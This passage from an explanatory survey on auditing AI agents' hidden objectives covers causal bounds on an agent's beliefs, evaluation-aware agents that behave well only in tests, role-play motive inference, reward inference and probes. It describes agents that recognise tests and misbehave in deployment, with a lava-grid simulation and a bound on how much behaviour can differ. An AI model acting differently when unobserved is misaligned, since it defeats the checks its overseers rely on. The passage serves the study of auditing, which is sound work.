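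| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Does well without the drug | Does well on the drug, model A | Does well on the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
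| Share doing well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Models A and B make identical predictions for everything the observer has seen, but when deciding about the drug, an AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and one with model B would choose treatment 0.

The ambiguity comes from the 60% of patients whose blood pressure is usually at level 0, because nobody has seen how they respond at level 1. Among the other 40%, everybody does well with treatment 1 and half do well with treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The 60% could raise or lower this lead by up to 0.6, so it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90% of patients were usually at level 1 and responded in the same proportions, the lead would be at least 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

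Bellot and colleagues also calculated the results under weaker assumptions. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible lead over it is above zero.

| Situation | Lowest possible lead of treatment 1 | Lowest possible lead of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the data exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may differ slightly from the data | −0.55 | −0.88 |
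| It maximises its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the official one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The third row concerns an AI that has learned a proxy for its intended objective. An observer can still learn something from the AI's behaviour, but only because of the assumption about how closely the proxy follows the official measure. Without such an assumption, both figures are −1, the lowest possible value.

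The bounds are conservative because they allow for every internal model that fits the data, however implausible. A doctor might reasonably use medical knowledge to dismiss a model in which a blood pressure drug reverses the effect of a treatment, but the AI's behaviour alone would not rule it out. Data from several environments can also narrow the bounds if the AI's beliefs are correct in each one.

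### Agents that can recognise a test

The medical AI acts the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that may not. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluators see the agent in only a limited set of situations.
2. The agent can respond to clues about whether an evaluation is under way.
3. Two possible agents act identically in every evaluated situation and differently elsewhere.

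Behavioural tests of this kind therefore cannot distinguish the two agents. Both are equally likely to produce any given test record, so an auditor who starts with a 1% suspicion will still be at 1% after a million tests.

A simulation illustrates this with two agents that cross a grid containing lava. The first always avoids the lava, while the second takes a shortcut through it when it sees few guardrails. In tests that always included guardrails, the first agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 runs and the second in 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. The result applies only to a fixed set of tests, because an evaluator who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the problem immediately.

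Any finite test covers only some situations, but an auditor can also read logs of the agent's real work. If the agent behaves differently there than in the test, the difference will eventually appear in the logs. This helps when harm builds up over many actions, but it may be too late if a single action does the damage.

How far the agent can act on the second premise depends on how good its clues are. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound,

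difference in behaviour ≤ √(2·I),

where I is the mutual information between the agent's observations and the setting, a measure of how much they reveal about whether it is in a test or in real use. The difference is the largest gap in the probability of any action or set of actions. If the agent's only clue is a signal that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the gap can be at most 10 percentage points. Making tests realistic therefore limits the problem, but it doesn't remove it. The same amount of information is enough for an agent to avoid an action in every test and take it in about one real case in 70, if it occasionally sees an unmistakable sign that the case is real.

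The conclusion rests mainly on the third premise, which assumes that a well-behaved agent has a double that misbehaves outside the tests. The argument doesn't show how likely that double is. Training might favour an agent with one consistent policy over one with a more complicated rule for tests. Santos-Grueiro answers this objection with a small language model that readily learned to give different harmless responses depending on whether its instructions mentioned an evaluation. The experiment shows that standard training can produce such a rule when somebody trains for it, but not how often the rule would arise by accident. The model also mostly failed to follow the rule when the instructions used different wording.

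A test can still reveal bad behaviour. Passing it rules out agents that would have failed, but not agents that behave well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

### Inferring motives from role-play

These theoretical results show that ambiguity exists, but not how much there is in practice. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured it for agents whose intended character they knew. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of the nine moral outlooks in the game Dungeons & Dragons, from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". For example, the dungeon contained a heavy golden idol, which a character seeking wealth should take and one seeking speed should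 leave.

After filtering, the researchers had about 1.2 million action sequences from 10,338 games. They trained one neural network to identify the motivation and another to identify the moral outlook, which they call a belief system. They also tested both networks, without retraining, on games played by other language models.

| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified (chance: 25%) | Belief system identified (chance: 11%) |
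|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 98–100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

Starace and Soule attribute the gap between the columns to the number of reasons an agent can have for the same action. An agent may help a stranger out of kindness, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance between two sides. Harmful actions have fewer innocent explanations, and the network identified 59% of chaotic evil characters but only 23% of lawful neutral ones. More evidence of the same kind helped little. When the researchers raised the share of rooms that tested a character's values from 30% to 81% and also recorded the agent's questions, the accuracy of an earlier type of network rose from 19% to 23%.

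The drop between rows matters to auditors because a recogniser that has learned one model's behaviour can fail badly on another without any sign of error. For Llama 3.3-70B, the network labelled 99% of games lawful good, although in a separate check this model played its characters as faithfully as the others did.

Role-play is useful because it gives researchers an answer to check against. It supports the idea that an observer can infer what an agent seeks more easily than why it seeks it. But the characters came from prompts, and an objective that a model acquires in training might affect its behaviour less consistently. The near-perfect score for motivations is also a best case, because the researchers kept only games in which the agent stayed in character at least 70% of the time, and no character had a reason to hide its motives. The networks also received the agent's questions, such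 as one about how much a sceptre was worth, so the score doesn't reflect inference from actions alone.

The 34% for belief systems is harder to interpret. In one encounter, a chaotic evil character reported a warden's abuse of prisoners to the authorities, and the scoring system gave the character 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. If the labels often fit the behaviour this loosely, some of the errors come from the role-play rather than from a limit on what behaviour can reveal.

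### Whether there is a goal to find

Goal recognition assumes that an agent has an objective to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such a measure shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

One criticised behavioural measure scores a mouse as seeking cheese to the extent that this aim predicts its movements. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants some, so the observer can't distinguish its search from aimless wandering. It is also unclear how precisely to specify the goal, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or just the cheese's protein. A second mouse adds more ambiguity, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may have a poor sense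 of smell.

The objection about the missing cheese is weak, because the observer can put some in the maze. The problem of precision is more serious for an audit, because the goals "copy the customer records" and "copy any valuable file" would produce the same log when the customer records are the only valuable file. The auditor needs to know whether the agent would also copy the payroll, but doesn't need to decide whether "wanting" is the right word for what it does.

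Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They argue that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence because the networks were linear. Multiplying the weights of a linear network's layers together gives the exact rule it follows, so a different analysis might well have succeeded.

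*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behaviour with internal evidence. Its agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. In grids containing a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. A recogniser with "get the key" among its candidate goals might have identified this as a possible second goal. The paper suggests instead that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

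They then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, so these moves may have been sensible responses to a mistaken picture. In the lift example, the mistaken map was the recogniser's rather than the agent's.

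The figure probably overstates how much the mistaken picture explains. There are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so even an arbitrary map would make some bad moves look good. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. Directly changing the internal activity in a single layer, at the positions the probe had read from, didn't affect the agent's choices, so the agent may not have been using the information there. The study shows how an agent represents a goal it has been given, but not how to discover an unknown one.

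### Reporting a range of possible rewards

If several rewards fit, an auditor can report all of them with their probabilities. *The Alignment Auditor* does this for language models that have had extra training, for example to make their text less toxic. It compares each model's output o⁺ with the output o⁻ that the model gave to the same prompt before that training. A fixed encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, φ(o), and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·φ(o). The probability that the extra training favours o⁺ is then

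P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))),

where α is a constant. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the weights θ, and a wide posterior means that many different rewards could explain the change.

The researchers split their data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed with each round. Uncertainty was higher for texts unlike those in the data, so an auditor could see where not to trust the inferred reward.

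The final check was to train the original model again using the average inferred reward. Training with the first round's reward produced broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward did. This is a stronger test than comparing predictions, because training tends to exploit any error in the reward.

However, the inferred reward can be wrong even when the posterior is narrow. The true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. The method also approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent, which can understate the uncertainty. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within about 0.1, the correct posterior standard deviation for each weight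 is about 0.7, but the approximation gives 0.1.

The test was also much easier than auditing one agent for hidden objectives using only its action log. The outputs were single replies of about 20 tokens, the auditor had examples from before and after the extra training, and the researchers knew the real reward, so they could check the answer.

### Experiments and evidence from inside the model

An auditor can learn more by changing the agent's situation. In the robot example, closing the door identifies the robot that values the loading bay at 11. If the post room is then moved 7 steps away, the robot that values the loading bay at 9 also switches destination. By finding the distance at which a robot switches, the auditor can measure, in steps, how much more it values one destination than the other.

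AI agents suit this kind of experiment unusually well because an auditor can restart the same model from the same point many times and change one detail, such as whether a file contains customer records or made-up names. Amin and Singh show that when there are many possible environments, picking the most informative one at each stage is close to the best strategy. But an experiment can only distinguish between explanations that predict different choices in it, so somebody has to think of the right change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that identifying a goal this way requires an agent that acts optimally and generalises perfectly, which language models are unlikely to do. The results can also mislead if the agent recognises the experiment, since it may behave well until the experiment ends.

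Internal evidence could help with agents like this. Santos-Grueiro notes that two agents with identical actions may still differ in their internal activity, and that a record of both might tell them apart. He doesn't assume that current tools are good enough to do this. The auditor also has to know what a difference means, since two agents can pursue the same goal through different internal processes.

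Suppose a probe gives a positive result for 80% of agents with a certain hidden objective and 2% of agents without it. If the log fits both kinds of agent equally well and the prior is 1%, the log leaves the probability at 1%, while a positive result from the probe raises it to

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29.

To find the 80% figure, researchers need agents they already know have the hidden objective, which in practice means training some to have it. The probe may work less well on an agent that acquired the same objective another way.
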